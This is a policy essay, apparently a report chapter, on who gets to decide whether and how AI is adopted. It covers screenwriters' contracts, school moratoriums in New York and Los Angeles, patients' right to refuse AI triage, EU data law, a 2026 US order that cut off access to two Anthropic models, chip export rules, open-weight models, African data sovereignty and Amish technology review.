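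American screenwriters won contract terms on AI after a 148-day strike in 2023. Their union, the Writers Guild of America, agreed with the studios that AI can't count as a writer and that its output can't count as source material. A studio that gives a writer an AI draft to rework therefore can't use the draft to reduce the writer's credit or rights. It must also tell the writer that the draft came from AI. Studios can't require writers to use AI, and writers need the studio's consent to use it. Michigan Public (2023) reports that 99 per cent of the members who voted approved the contract.

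The 2023 contract left open a large dispute over training AI on writers' scripts. The Guild reserved the right to argue that this breaks the contract or the law, but the studios didn't agree to stop. According to the WGA's summary, the 2026 contract, which runs until May 2030, requires studios to notify the Guild in writing if they license writers' work to train a commercial generative AI system. The Guild can then ask to discuss the licence, including payment for writers, but it can't veto the licence, and writers aren't guaranteed a share of the money.

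The Guild had other priorities in 2026, as its health fund was in trouble. The new contract should bring the fund at least $321 million in extra contributions. Members approved the contract by 4,282 votes to 456 (WGA, 2026). A union has to bargain over AI along with everything else its members need, so a weak AI clause may just mean that they needed something else more.

Nurses could bargain for similar terms, such as a promise that managers will not penalise them for departing from the ranking. But the writers could stop production for months, whereas many nurses are less free to strike, for legal reasons or because patients would suffer.

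There is less evidence on whether consulting workers changes how employers use AI. Lane, Williams and Broecke (2023) surveyed workers and firms in finance and manufacturing in seven countries for the OECD paper *The impact of AI on the workplace*. Workers whose employers consulted them about new technology were more likely to report that AI had improved their performance and working conditions. This correlation may arise because considerate employers both consult their staff and choose better software. The survey also doesn't show that any employer dropped or redesigned a system because workers objected.

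There is better evidence on whether worker power stops investment, though it isn't about AI. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) studied a 1994 German reform that ended compulsory worker seats on the boards of newly founded stock corporations but kept them at older ones. It found that worker representation did not reduce investment and may have increased it.

### New York and Los Angeles

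On 2 September 2026, the two largest school systems in the United States announced restrictions on pupils' use of generative AI. In New York, Mayor Zohran Mamdani and his schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, decided that no pupil from nursery age to eighth grade (about age 14) may use software with generative AI for one school year. This affects nearly 600,000 pupils, or two-thirds of the system's total, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). The policy has exceptions for pupils with disabilities and those learning English. Up to 50,000 high school pupils may use five approved tools under a teacher's supervision, mostly for less than an hour a week.

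Teachers in New York City's public schools may still use AI to plan lessons. They may not use it to grade work, monitor behaviour or decide which class a pupil joins, according to the school system's *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*. In April 2027, a coalition that includes pupils, parents, teachers and unions will recommend what to do next.

In Los Angeles, senior administrators blocked generative AI for all pupils on their own authority. The elected school board had voted in June to limit screen time and had set up a committee to work out an AI policy. *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* (Blume, 2026) reports that board members learned of the moratorium at the committee's first meeting. One of them, Nick Melvoin, didn't object to the moratorium but expressed "some discomfort" that it hadn't come from the board. Parents who had come to demand a moratorium thanked the officials instead.

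The Los Angeles decision illustrates why Lazar separates who holds power from whether they use it well. The parents got what they wanted, but officials who can impose a moratorium without telling the board could presumably lift one the same way. The board can fix this by voting on the policy itself, but one rule would still cover about 378,000 pupils whose families disagree. For this reason, Meg Leta Jones, a Georgetown professor interviewed in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026), prefers that schools or local communities decide.

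### What a school can enforce

The Los Angeles school district uses filtering software that blocks any website or app it classifies as an AI tool. The filter works on school laptops, and on personal devices when pupils sign in with a school account. Dale explains in *LAUSD students barred from AI use* that the district can't otherwise stop pupils from using AI at home. Many probably do. *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools* cites a 2025 survey in which 54 per cent of American middle and high school pupils said they used AI for school.

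A study by Rismanchian and colleagues of a maths platform before and after ChatGPT appeared suggests how chatbot use at home can affect learning. Afterwards, students spent less time on practice problems they could easily paste into a chatbot than on problems with graphs, which were harder to enter. They also did worse on the easily pasted kind in supervised tests. A filter on school laptops does not prevent this, but a school can set more work in class and rely less on homework for grades.

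Even on school devices, AI is hard to separate from other software. Drawing and presentation programs include it, and so do tools that translate text or read it aloud. The Los Angeles school district at first told pupils not to interact with the AI summaries in Google's search results, but the summaries appear at the top of the page, where pupils can hardly avoid reading them. The district has since reportedly blocked them with another company's app.

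In November, Google announced that from January schools must either accept AI in its search engine or stop using the search engine. Schools can still turn off Google's separate chatbot, Gemini. Google says it is responding to requests for more control, and that the new default will guide pupils through problems instead of giving quick answers (*New AI 'Ultimatum' Sparks Concern Over Google's Power in California Schools*, LA School Report, 2026). Kelly Gonez, who chairs the Los Angeles committee, called the move an effort to "hold school districts hostage" (Merod, *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?*, 2026).

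The Los Angeles school district still has the legal right to refuse AI, but Google has made refusing harder. The district could switch to another search engine, but replacing all the Google software its teachers use every day would be much harder. If Google added AI to that software on the same terms, the district might have no practical way to refuse it.

Both districts blocked ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23, but by August 2023 New York had dropped its ban and Los Angeles was considering looser rules, according to Tech Policy Press' *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (2026).

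### Deciding on 52 studies

New York City Mayor Mamdani said he had yet to see a study, other than those sponsored by AI companies, showing that AI benefits elementary or middle school pupils (NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference* (2026)). In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford reviewed the research and found that only 52 of the 1,686 papers in their collection gave strong evidence of cause and effect. Of the 868 papers new to the collection, 201 were trials or similar studies, but only 32 met that standard. Most of the new studies took place in colleges and universities, and only five of the new studies on students were in American schools.

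Students generally learned more when they used AI to understand material than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. In one American study, middle school pupils who had an AI tutor learned significantly more of the material they practised, but only if they had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. A later test showed no significant overall improvement. These results come close to contradicting Mamdani's claim, but they aren't a strong reason to put AI in every classroom.

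Scarce evidence doesn't by itself favour a ban, since a ban can also deprive pupils of something useful. What matters is whether the district will know more at the end of it. Suppose officials think there is a 70 per cent chance that an AI tutor adds four weeks of learning a year and a 30 per cent chance that it costs pupils four weeks. If they adopt it now, the expected gain is

0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 4 = 1.6 weeks a year

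If they wait a year for a trial that settles the question, they will adopt the tutor only if it works, so the expected gain in each later year is 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 weeks. Compared with adopting it now, pupils lose 1.6 weeks in the first year and gain 1.2 weeks in each later year, so they can expect to be better off by the end of the third year. But if the trial produces no answer, pupils lose the 1.6 weeks without anyone learning whether the tutor works. These numbers are invented, and they assume that a district that adopted the tutor immediately would never discover that it was failing.

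New York's pilots may not show how AI affects the younger pupils covered by its moratorium, because the pilots are in high schools. Schools also apply to join, so those in the pilots may be unusually keen or well run. If more schools apply than the city can accept, it could choose among them by lottery and compare the schools that were picked with those that were not. Walker and colleagues advise districts to test particular tools in the setting where pupils will use them.

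Teachers' use of AI deserves testing too, since both districts still allow it. In a trial in Türkiye, giving teachers an AI tool reduced their pupils' motivation and confidence, although nobody had told the pupils about it. Test scores also fell among the weaker teachers' pupils.

### A patient's right to refuse

Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argue in *The right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning by artificial intelligence* (2020) that a patient should be able to insist on a human doctor. They give three reasons:

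- Doctors help patients work out what they value and act on it. Software that recommends the treatment with the longest expected survival may suit someone who would rather have a shorter life with less pain very badly.
- AI systems can be biased and hard to understand, so a patient may be unable to find out whether a system makes more mistakes about people like her.
- A patient may have reasonable fears about what AI will do to health care over time, and may not want to contribute to it.

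The third reason is unusual in medical ethics because it concerns society more than the patient's own treatment. It resembles a conscientious objection. A woman could believe that the software reads her scan better than her doctor does and still refuse to have it used, because she thinks doctors will lose their skills if every patient agrees to it.

In his 2020 reply *Should we have a right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning by artificial intelligence?*, Iñigo de Miguel Beriain accepts this right but bases it on individual autonomy and respect for different ways of life. He would limit it when refusal would cause the patient unnecessary harm, cost too much or deprive other patients of adequate care.

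The extra staff time a hospital needs depends heavily on how many patients refuse AI. Suppose a radiologist needs eight minutes to read a scan alone and four with AI. If five patients in a hundred refuse, the hospital needs 20 extra minutes of her time. If fifty refuse, it needs more than three extra hours, and other patients wait longer for their results.

Care without AI may also get worse. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had started using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the share of patients in whom they found a growth fell from 28.4 per cent before its introduction to 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the fall. But if doctors do lose skill in this way, patients who refuse AI will get a worse examination than they would have had before its introduction, and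 the woman who refused it because she feared this was right to worry.

### Article 22 and the Schufa judgment

European law gives patients a narrower right than the one Ploug and Holm propose. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main data protection law, covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give her side and contest the result. Decisions based on health data are allowed only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

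A bank could try to get around the word "solely" by having an employee sign whatever the computer recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023. Schufa, a German credit agency, calculated the probability that people would repay their debts. A lender refused a woman on the basis of her score, and she wanted to know how Schufa had worked it out. Schufa argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Had the court ruled otherwise, neither company would have had to answer for the decision under Article 22. The court also treated the article as a general prohibition, so people are protected even if they haven't objected.

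*Better together* cites the judgment as one of two in which the court linked human intervention with fairness. At the hospital, software that assigned beds overnight without human approval would probably come under Article 22, because a delay in emergency care can seriously affect a patient. During the day, the article would probably not apply if nurses assessed each patient and often departed from the ranking. But if they followed 399 rankings out of 400 without assessing the patients themselves, a patient could argue that they drew strongly on the score.

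A patient who won that argument could get a nurse to make a real judgement, but could not insist that the nurse ignore the software. Consent is also a doubtful basis for automated triage because it must be freely given, and a man with chest pain is unlikely to refuse anything that might get him to a doctor sooner.

### Opting out of a queue

An individual right to refuse AI works when one person can opt out without changing much for everyone else. A hospital can usually read one patient's scan without AI and leave other patients' care much as it was. Scriptwriting is similar, which is why the Guild could win each writer the right not to use AI. But one patient can't opt out of an AI-managed emergency queue without affecting the others, because each patient's place depends on everyone else's.

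Suppose one doctor sees a patient every 15 minutes. A woman with stomach pain refuses the ranking system, so the hospital keeps her records out of it and a nurse assesses her instead. The nurse would have put her second in the queue, with a 15-minute wait. But the software moves three other patients ahead of her, so she is now fifth and waits an hour, even though it never assessed her.

The hospital could try to protect her in several ways:

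- **Keep her second.** The nurse would have to rank everyone by hand to find out where the woman belonged. The three patients whom the software had moved up would then wait longer because of her refusal, even if they were sicker.
- **Alternate between two lists.** If twelve people are waiting and three have refused, those three go second, fourth and sixth, however ill they are. Patients would soon learn that refusing AI gets them seen faster.
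- **Run a separate queue with its own staff.** A week has 168 hours, so one nurse on duty around the clock means employing at least four and a half nurses on 37.5-hour weeks, before holidays and sick leave. The queue would also need its own doctors, or it would take their time from everyone else.

People therefore have to decide together whether to use the ranking system. The same is true of a school's search engine if the whole class uses it, though one pupil can easily do without an AI tutor. If a teacher uses a chatbot to plan a lesson for all thirty pupils, a parent can't get her child a lesson planned without AI.

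A collective decision can still be wrong for some patients. If the district accepts the system and it underestimates how sick seasonal farm workers are, a fair vote does not help a farm worker who was outvoted. He needs a right he can use while staying in the shared queue, such as asking a nurse to reassess him and move him up. This delays other patients only if the nurse finds that he is sicker than the software estimated.

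Nurses work together for years and can elect a council or join a union. Patients in a waiting room have little chance to organise, because they are strangers who will be gone by the evening. Apart from patient organisations, their best chance of a collective say is through the district council, as residents, before they fall ill, but the lorry driver who was passing through doesn't have that option.

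## Can a nation choose its own course on AI?

The hospital's district can refuse the ranking system, but it can't make a foreign company keep supplying it, and often the national government can't either. Suppose the system sends patients' details to a large model that an American company runs on its own computers. Even if parliament passed a careful law on triage software and the district voted for the product under that law, the system could still stop working because American officials had written to the supplier. In June 2026, the world lost access to two models in this way.

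### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. On 12 June the US government, citing national security, ordered the company to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including its own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that it had to switch the models off for all customers because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a method of getting round Fable 5's safeguards. It disagreed with the order but obeyed.

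The government lifted the controls on 30 June and access returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic also promised American officials early access to its most advanced models, staff to help test them and computing capacity for government research. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. The commitments give other governments no part in such approvals.

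Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, reports a British MP's complaint that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5. But the model had been out for only three days, and Anthropic's other models kept working, so not many hospitals can have relied on it. The episode is good evidence that a government can suddenly cut off access to a model, but weak evidence of how much damage that would cause. The damage would be far more serious if an order covered every American model after emergency departments had used them for five years.

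Sanctions have had similar effects on a smaller scale. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) gives the example of Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, who can no longer use American digital services because of US sanctions. JusticeInfo cites an Associated Press report that the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, lost access to a Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider, but Microsoft says it never stopped its services to the court, according to Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC*. Both claims could be true if only Khan's account was disconnected.

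None of this changed any country's laws. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) warns that countries that depend on foreign AI may keep their formal sovereignty but lose practical control. The district likewise had the legal right to refuse a function, but a software update added it anyway.

### What a state needs, and who can take it away

| What the state needs | How it can get it | Who could cut it off, and how fast |
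|---|---|---|
| Chips | Buy them, mostly from Nvidia | The US government can stop new deliveries, but installed chips keep working |
| Computing capacity | Rent it from a cloud company or build data centres | The cloud company or its government, within hours; a state's own data centre is safer |
| Energy | Build power stations and lines, or import power | A neighbour that exports power, at once |
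| Models | Rent access, download one or train one | The supplier or its government can end rented access within hours, but can't remotely delete a downloaded copy |
| Data | Collect it at home or license it | A foreign host, if it holds the only usable copy |
| Skilled people | Train or hire them | Employers abroad, over several years |
| Power over suppliers | It can't buy this, which comes mainly from the size of its market | A supplier that would rather leave than obey |

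Chips are the hardest of these to replace. According to Quartz, Nvidia has about 90 per cent of the market for AI chips, its only serious rival is also American, and American firms make most of the servers that hold the chips. American export rules therefore affect deals in which neither party is American.

The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, because American officials fear that buyers there will pass them on to China. Qualifying customers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale, so an American cloud company could equip a data centre in Brazil more easily than a Brazilian company could.

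The rule also covers data centres anywhere in the world that give Chinese companies significant remote access to such chips. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. That equals only about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022. A Malaysian data centre may have to choose between its Chinese customers and its next delivery of chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the official reason, that companies could otherwise get round existing limits by renting chips in third countries.

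Exports that need a licence may still be approved, and American policy changes often. In 2025 the government restricted sales of one Nvidia chip to China and later reversed the decision. The November rule also abolished an export classification for the trained parameters of AI models. *After Claude Fable 5 Ban*, published by it-daily, identifies that classification as the legal basis of the June order. Even if that is right, the government could create a new classification, so a country planning a data centre for 2030 can't rely on this year's rules.

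A country that rents AI models from abroad can lose access to them even if they run on computers at home. The French AI and Digital Council points out that hosting data and computing power in France might help in negotiations, but wouldn't stop anyone from switching off an American service. It also thinks France has too few jobs at the frontier of AI to keep its own specialists, although American restrictions on foreigners give it a chance to recruit some.

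### Regulating access to a large market

The European Union's main leverage over AI companies is access to its market. A company that sells there must follow EU law wherever its engineers work, and the AI Act allows fines of up to 7 per cent of worldwide turnover for using practices it bans. Brookings accepts that this kind of power has changed how large American companies behave.

A nation's freedom to choose its own course on AI depends on the size of its market. Suppose a rule costs a supplier $20 million a year to follow. The supplier will pay to keep $2 billion in European earnings, but it will leave a small country where it earns $1 million. The small country can do better by copying a European rule, because the supplier has already paid to comply. In GovInsider's *The real test of AI governance isn't in Brussels*, Mohamed Shareef, a former technology minister in the Maldives, describes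 a small state buying a digital identity system. The state may have two credible suppliers, its contract hardly matters to either, and its data may already be in a foreign cloud that it can't leave.

Like a district's veto, regulation doesn't produce an alternative. No European fine could have restored Fable 5, because Anthropic was obeying an American order. Brookings therefore calls regulation without independent capability "dependence management".

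The EU could also use its purchasing power, since its public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and works. In June 2026, the European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act with four levels for assessing how independent a supplier is. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty*, the aim is to ensure that no supplier holds a "kill switch" over sensitive public work. Nolan reports that only about 10 per cent of cloud contracts would carry a strong standard, and quotes one critic who calls the plan "very feeble". But 10 per cent might be enough if it covered critical services, such as emergency departments, rather than low-risk ones.

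### Building national models and computing capacity

Building AI costs far more. In February 2025 the EU announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for "gigafactories", very large data centres for training models. In July 2026 it invited bids for up to seven of them, offering up to €10 billion of public money and hoping for €20 billion from investors. They should open around the middle of 2028. The combined €30 billion is about 5 per cent of what Brookings expects five American companies to spend on capital projects in 2026.

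Domestic AI projects can also depend on the same foreign suppliers. Japan's Noetra project, in which 44 companies and organisations have invested, is developing models for robots and factories. It plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so the US government could still delay its expansion with an export ban. Japan would be less vulnerable than if it rented a model, because the chips it already had would keep running and it would have time to adapt. The South Korean government says its country produced eight notable AI models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China.

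A country can develop its own AI without trying to match the leading models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes how a Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its parameters, data and training code. The model is Apertus, which the citizens' assembly in Lausanne wanted to keep funding. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor whom Nolan interviewed, thinks Europe should develop smaller models that need less electricity. She doubts that closing a gap of a few percentage points would justify the cost of a race.

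Her argument is persuasive for ranking patients, where a hospital can test whether a modest model is good enough, but weaker for defence against cyberattacks, because the attacker may have a better model.

### Running open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own computers. If the hospital's system used one, no one could switch it off by sending the developer a letter. The country also wouldn't have to pay to train the model, though it would still have to pay to run it. Amazon's Ergo, for example, has about 1.1 trillion parameters. At four bits each, they take up 550 gigabytes, so holding them requires at least seven H100 chips.

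Open-weight models are no longer far behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, finds when a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score on a broad index. On 3 December, the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group, uses a different index and finds that the lag has averaged four months since January. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a longer lag in cybersecurity, of six to seven months.

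A country that relies on these models relies on somebody continuing to release new ones. Kimi was 64 days behind when its parameters came out on 4 November, and 29 days later it was 93 days behind because time had passed. If releases stopped, a hospital could keep using its copy for years, but a cyber defence agency would soon need something newer.

In a November 2026 report, the Republican chairs of the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party warned that American companies were becoming dependent on Chinese open-weight models. They compared the models to telephone equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which was cheap and worked well, but which Congress later had to set up a $5 billion programme to remove. The chairs think models could be harder to remove, because developers adapt and rename them and build them into other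 products. New licences already require some large users to negotiate separate terms, and the Chinese government has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its best models.

The companies' own evidence is more reassuring. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs modified Chinese models on servers in the United States, and that neither it nor the delivery company DoorDash has paid a Chinese developer anything. The committees accept that using US servers greatly reduces the risk of user data going straight to China. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one model built into a larger system, but said it could switch away from most others more easily. Replacing that model would be a real burden, but unlike Fable 5's users, DoorDash would have a working model throughout.

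The chairs are right that running a model on your own computers doesn't give you full control of it. A model can behave in ways that ordinary tests don't reveal, and none of the 16 notable open releases Mozilla examined came with the full account of its training data that open-source rules require. Anyone can also remove a model's safeguards, at a cost of a few thousand dollars in computing, according to the House report. A hospital that downloads a model therefore takes on testing and security work it would otherwise leave to the supplier.

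American politicians accept dependence when it is on American models. In a letter, Senator Tom Cotton's office favours getting customers worldwide to build on these models, "where we can set standards, norms, and dependencies". A third country has reason to avoid building everything around one developer's model, whether Chinese or American.

### The African case for self-determined AI

African researchers often start by asking who does the work and who benefits. In *Toward Self-Determined AI Development in Africa* (2026), Teanna Barrett, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, argues that each earlier leap in technology relied on exploiting Africa and its diaspora, and that AI follows the same pattern. People label training data in inhumane conditions, conflict surrounds the mining of minerals for computer hardware, and many researchers lack electricity and computing power.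 Foreign institutions then rank African countries near the bottom for "AI readiness" and use the rankings when deciding what to fund.

Barrett compares data to cash crops. Lenders pressed newly independent countries to grow crops for export, and when prices fell, those countries' economies stopped growing while the investors lost little. If Africans now collect data mainly to make foreign models more diverse, they could be left with a product that only foreigners want. Barrett wants local people to lead and own data collections that answer their own questions. One example is Masakhane, a grassroots network that works on African languages and discourages "parachute research", in which outsiders fly in, take their findings home and leave little behind.

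The comparison has limits because a community can license a dataset and still use it, whereas a harvest is gone once sold. The argument is stronger on who sets the terms. African Business' *Building AI on African terms* (2026) likewise treats digital sovereignty as a way to increase bargaining power, and expresses scepticism about rules that merely keep data inside a country's borders. A law requiring a Kenyan hospital's records to stay in Nairobi, for example, would be of little help if an American company owned the data centre and the software.

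Bargaining power differs between the three resources. A government can set minimum pay for data labelling, but the employer may move the work to a cheaper country, so neighbouring countries would have to act together. Mineral deposits can't move, which gives a producing country more leverage when buyers have few other sources. But the profits could still go to a mining company or an armed group instead of the people living near the mine.

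A country short of electricity has to decide whether to supply data centres with it. A data centre that draws 20 megawatts around the clock uses about 175 million kilowatt-hours a year. That would give 350,000 households 500 kilowatt-hours each, enough for lights, phones, a fan and a small fridge. The data centre might still be worth having if it pays for new power lines that villages can use. In a region where hundreds of millions of people have no electricity, those people should have a say in the decision.

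Barrett doesn't assume that African governments will give them one. She draws on the philosopher Paulin Hountondji, who argues that governments concentrated power after independence and pushed civil society aside, so that national plans ignored what most people needed. Bot Populi's *AI is Africa's new development mantra* reports a similar criticism of foreign aid, that donors can remain in charge of projects despite "local ownership". Barrett also wants communities to be able to refuse data technology altogether, and designers to make sure people who don't use it can still take a full part in society.

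### Sovereignty for whom?

At a summit in Paris in February 2025, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, called AI a question of "sovereignty and strategic self-determination", according to Chatham House. His phrase does not distinguish the state from its people, though the human rights covenants give the right of self-determination to peoples. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) write in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* that "AI sovereignty" remains poorly defined. Some governments mean complete self-sufficiency by it, while others want more say over how systems operate.

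AI sovereignty is a vague goal, which makes it easy to sell. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) examines how technology companies use the idea to market local data storage, "sovereign clouds" and models in more languages, and notes that states have long invoked sovereignty in their own interest too. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* mentions a "sovereign cloud" that the French company Thales is developing with Google. Such a service may protect data well, but if it needs software updates from Google, a buyer should ask how long it would run without them.

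Suppose the health ministry replaces the American ranking system with one from a national company, runs it in a national data centre and orders every hospital to use it. No foreign government can now switch the system off, but the district, which could refuse the American product, can't refuse this one. The national company has gained a guaranteed customer, and the ministry could cut off access for a hospital that complained too much.

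One reply is that citizens can vote out their own government but not a foreign one. This is a good reason to prefer national control in a democracy with working courts, but it is weak where the government doesn't face fair elections. Even in a democracy, an election every few years is a clumsy way to contest one piece of hospital software. A national system would add to districts' choices if the ministry let them refuse it, or if it published the model, as the Swiss consortium did, so that others could inspect and adapt it.

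### Small states and shared capacity

For most countries, full self-sufficiency in AI would waste money needed for nurses and schools. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* calls it too expensive, too slow and usually impossible. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI sovereignty possible?*, agree that it is out of reach for almost every country, because minerals, chips, networks and talent come from so many places. The Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* argues that only the United States and China can even attempt it.

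This argument is convincing against full independence, but a country can want less than that. It may only need a second supplier, or enough computing power to keep its hospitals and power grid running for a few months. Sharing the cost with other countries makes this affordable. If a useful computing centre costs €1 billion, a country of 500,000 people would pay €2,000 per person on its own, while ten countries with a combined population of 50 million would pay €20 per person.

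Brookings proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea pool resources for work that needs scale, such as large training runs, while each country controls how it uses the results. Members would get access in proportion to what they contribute, and large decisions would need a supermajority so no single country could dominate or block them. As European precedents, Brookings contrasts Airbus with Gaia-X, a European cloud project. Airbus had capital, binding orders from customers and a company responsible for delivering aircraft. Gaia-X had a standards association and little money, and never produced a rival to the American cloud companies.

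Countries that share computing capacity still have to settle who decides how it is used. The others could outvote a small member on whose work gets computing time, and a rule that ties access to contributions favours rich members. But a small member would still have a vote and a written agreement, and no foreign government had either when Fable 5 disappeared. The agreement could reserve a minimum share of capacity for emergency services and let a departing member take its data and copies of the models.

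The United States may not welcome such groups. It leads Pax Silica, an alliance on AI supply chains with 24 signatories. Brookings cites a Reuters report on a draft State Department letter that would bar signatories from "duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations. Reuters couldn't establish whether anyone would send the letter, which was probably aimed mainly at a Chinese-led organisation. But the United States also depends on foreign technology, including European chipmaking machines and South Korean memory, so a group that includes those suppliers would be harder to punish than one small state.

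A hospital in such a group could use an American model on ordinary days and keep a downloaded one on the shared computers as a backup. It would have to test the backup every few months and make sure nurses can still rank patients themselves if both models stop working.

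## Can a community wait, withdraw or hold out when others adopt AI?

The district can still change its mind about the ranking system as long as the hospital's nurses can rank patients without software. It may well need to, because it first decides when it knows least about how the system will work there. It could learn more by waiting, but other hospitals may adopt the system in the meantime, making refusal harder.

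### Early ignorance, late costs

In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this timing problem, which scholars now call Collingridge's dilemma. While a technology is new, people can still control it, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

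In the first month, the hospital could drop the ranking system in an afternoon, but nobody would know yet whether it underrates seasonal farm workers. Five years later, an analyst could measure any such bias precisely. Suppose she finds that the system does $100,000 more harm than good each year. If leaving costs $50,000, the hospital recovers the money in six months. If five years of habit have raised the cost to $400,000, recovering it takes four years, so a board that plans only three years ahead would keep the system even though it wouldn't buy it again.

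Delay can also make action useless. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) gives the example of a flaw in a widely used share-trading program. A regulator who steps in early may prevent losses but has little information to act on. By the time better information is available, intervention may no longer work.

An early refusal is partly a guess, so it isn't always a community's best choice. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge thought the dilemma could be overcome. He wanted people to make choices they could correct later. According to Genus and Stirling, his advice included keeping other options open, managing how entrenched a technology becomes and preferring many small units to a few large ones. A health ministry that followed this advice would let fifty hospitals choose among several ranking systems on short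 contracts, instead of buying one system for all fifty. Training and support would cost more, but a bad choice would harm fewer patients, and officials could compare the hospitals' results.

### How Amish districts review technology

The Amish, a Christian group in North America, regularly review technologies as part of church life. Risse (2023), in *Political Theory of the Digital Age*, explains that their communities bar any technology they suspect of weakening community ties, making them more dependent on the government or on non-Amish neighbours, or threatening a virtuous life. Risse, a philosopher at Harvard, recommends the attitude rather than the particular rules. He wants a political process in which innovations must meet a high burden of proof, and he suspects that the rest of us, not the Amish, are trapped by technological change we have little say in.

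Nolt, in *You hold the whole world in your hand*, describes how the Amish decide. The usual unit is a church district of about 16 to 20 households. Twice a year, before communion, its members review their rules, called the *Ordnung*. Every baptised man and woman has an equal vote, although the bishop largely controls the agenda. The burden of proof is on change, but members have a good deal of room to experiment. Someone may use a new device for months or years before the district accepts it or asks them to stop. Leaders may also allow a technology temporarily, or wait to see what it does to another district, according to Amish America's *What is the Amish Ordnung?*

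In the early 1900s, for example, Amish households in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, installed telephones at home. After gossip on the lines led to a series of quarrels, the households jointly disconnected their telephones in 1910. Families later shared telephones in booths at the ends of farm lanes. The Amish often distinguish between using and owning a thing in this way, so a man who may not own a car may still hire a driver.

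Mobile phones were harder to decide on because they kept changing. Amish builders began using them in the early 1990s at sites without landlines. Some districts tolerated them as telephones, but the phones then gained cameras and internet access. Nolt found that some districts had since replaced mobile phones with a portable wireless phone that can't send texts or go online. The hospital would have a similar problem if an update added new functions to its software, and it could likewise judge each function separately.

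Most towns lack the conditions that make this process work. 80,000 residents can't talk a question through as twenty households can. The Amish judge a technology mainly by its effect on their community, whereas the people the hospital serves may disagree about whether speed, privacy or human contact matters most. The Amish hold their review every six months, whether or not anyone campaigns for it. Members promise at baptism to obey the rules, and the church may excommunicate those who break them. A town can't demand such a promise from its residents, and a group that does makes it harder for members to leave.

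The Amish also face outside pressure. Business owners argued that they needed phones to make a living, especially during and after the 2009 recession, when competition for customers grew. Some Amish people already use AI, according to Amish America's *How Some Amish Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, and their communities have not yet worked out whether it helps or interferes with family life.

A town can still copy the regular review by using a sunset clause, so that the ranking system's supporters have to make their case again every two years. But Risse's high burden of proof works only if people can also experiment, much as the Amish do, because a new system's supporters can't meet that burden if nobody may try it out.

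### Who cancels a system, and why

Governments sometimes withdraw automated systems. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) lists 61 cases in which public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand paused, cancelled or banned them. In 31 cases the system was already in use, in 9 it had reached the pilot stage and in 3 it was still in development. The other 18 were pre-emptive bans or moratoriums, many of them on facial recognition. More than half of the cases concerned policing and the law, and only one concerned health.

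Most cancellations had several causes. In 31 cases, officials doubted that the system worked. Civil society groups had criticised or protested against 26 of the systems, journalists had investigated 24, and legal action played a part in 19. Outsiders mattered most once a system was running. Of the 31 systems already in use, 18 ended after a government review or a legal challenge.

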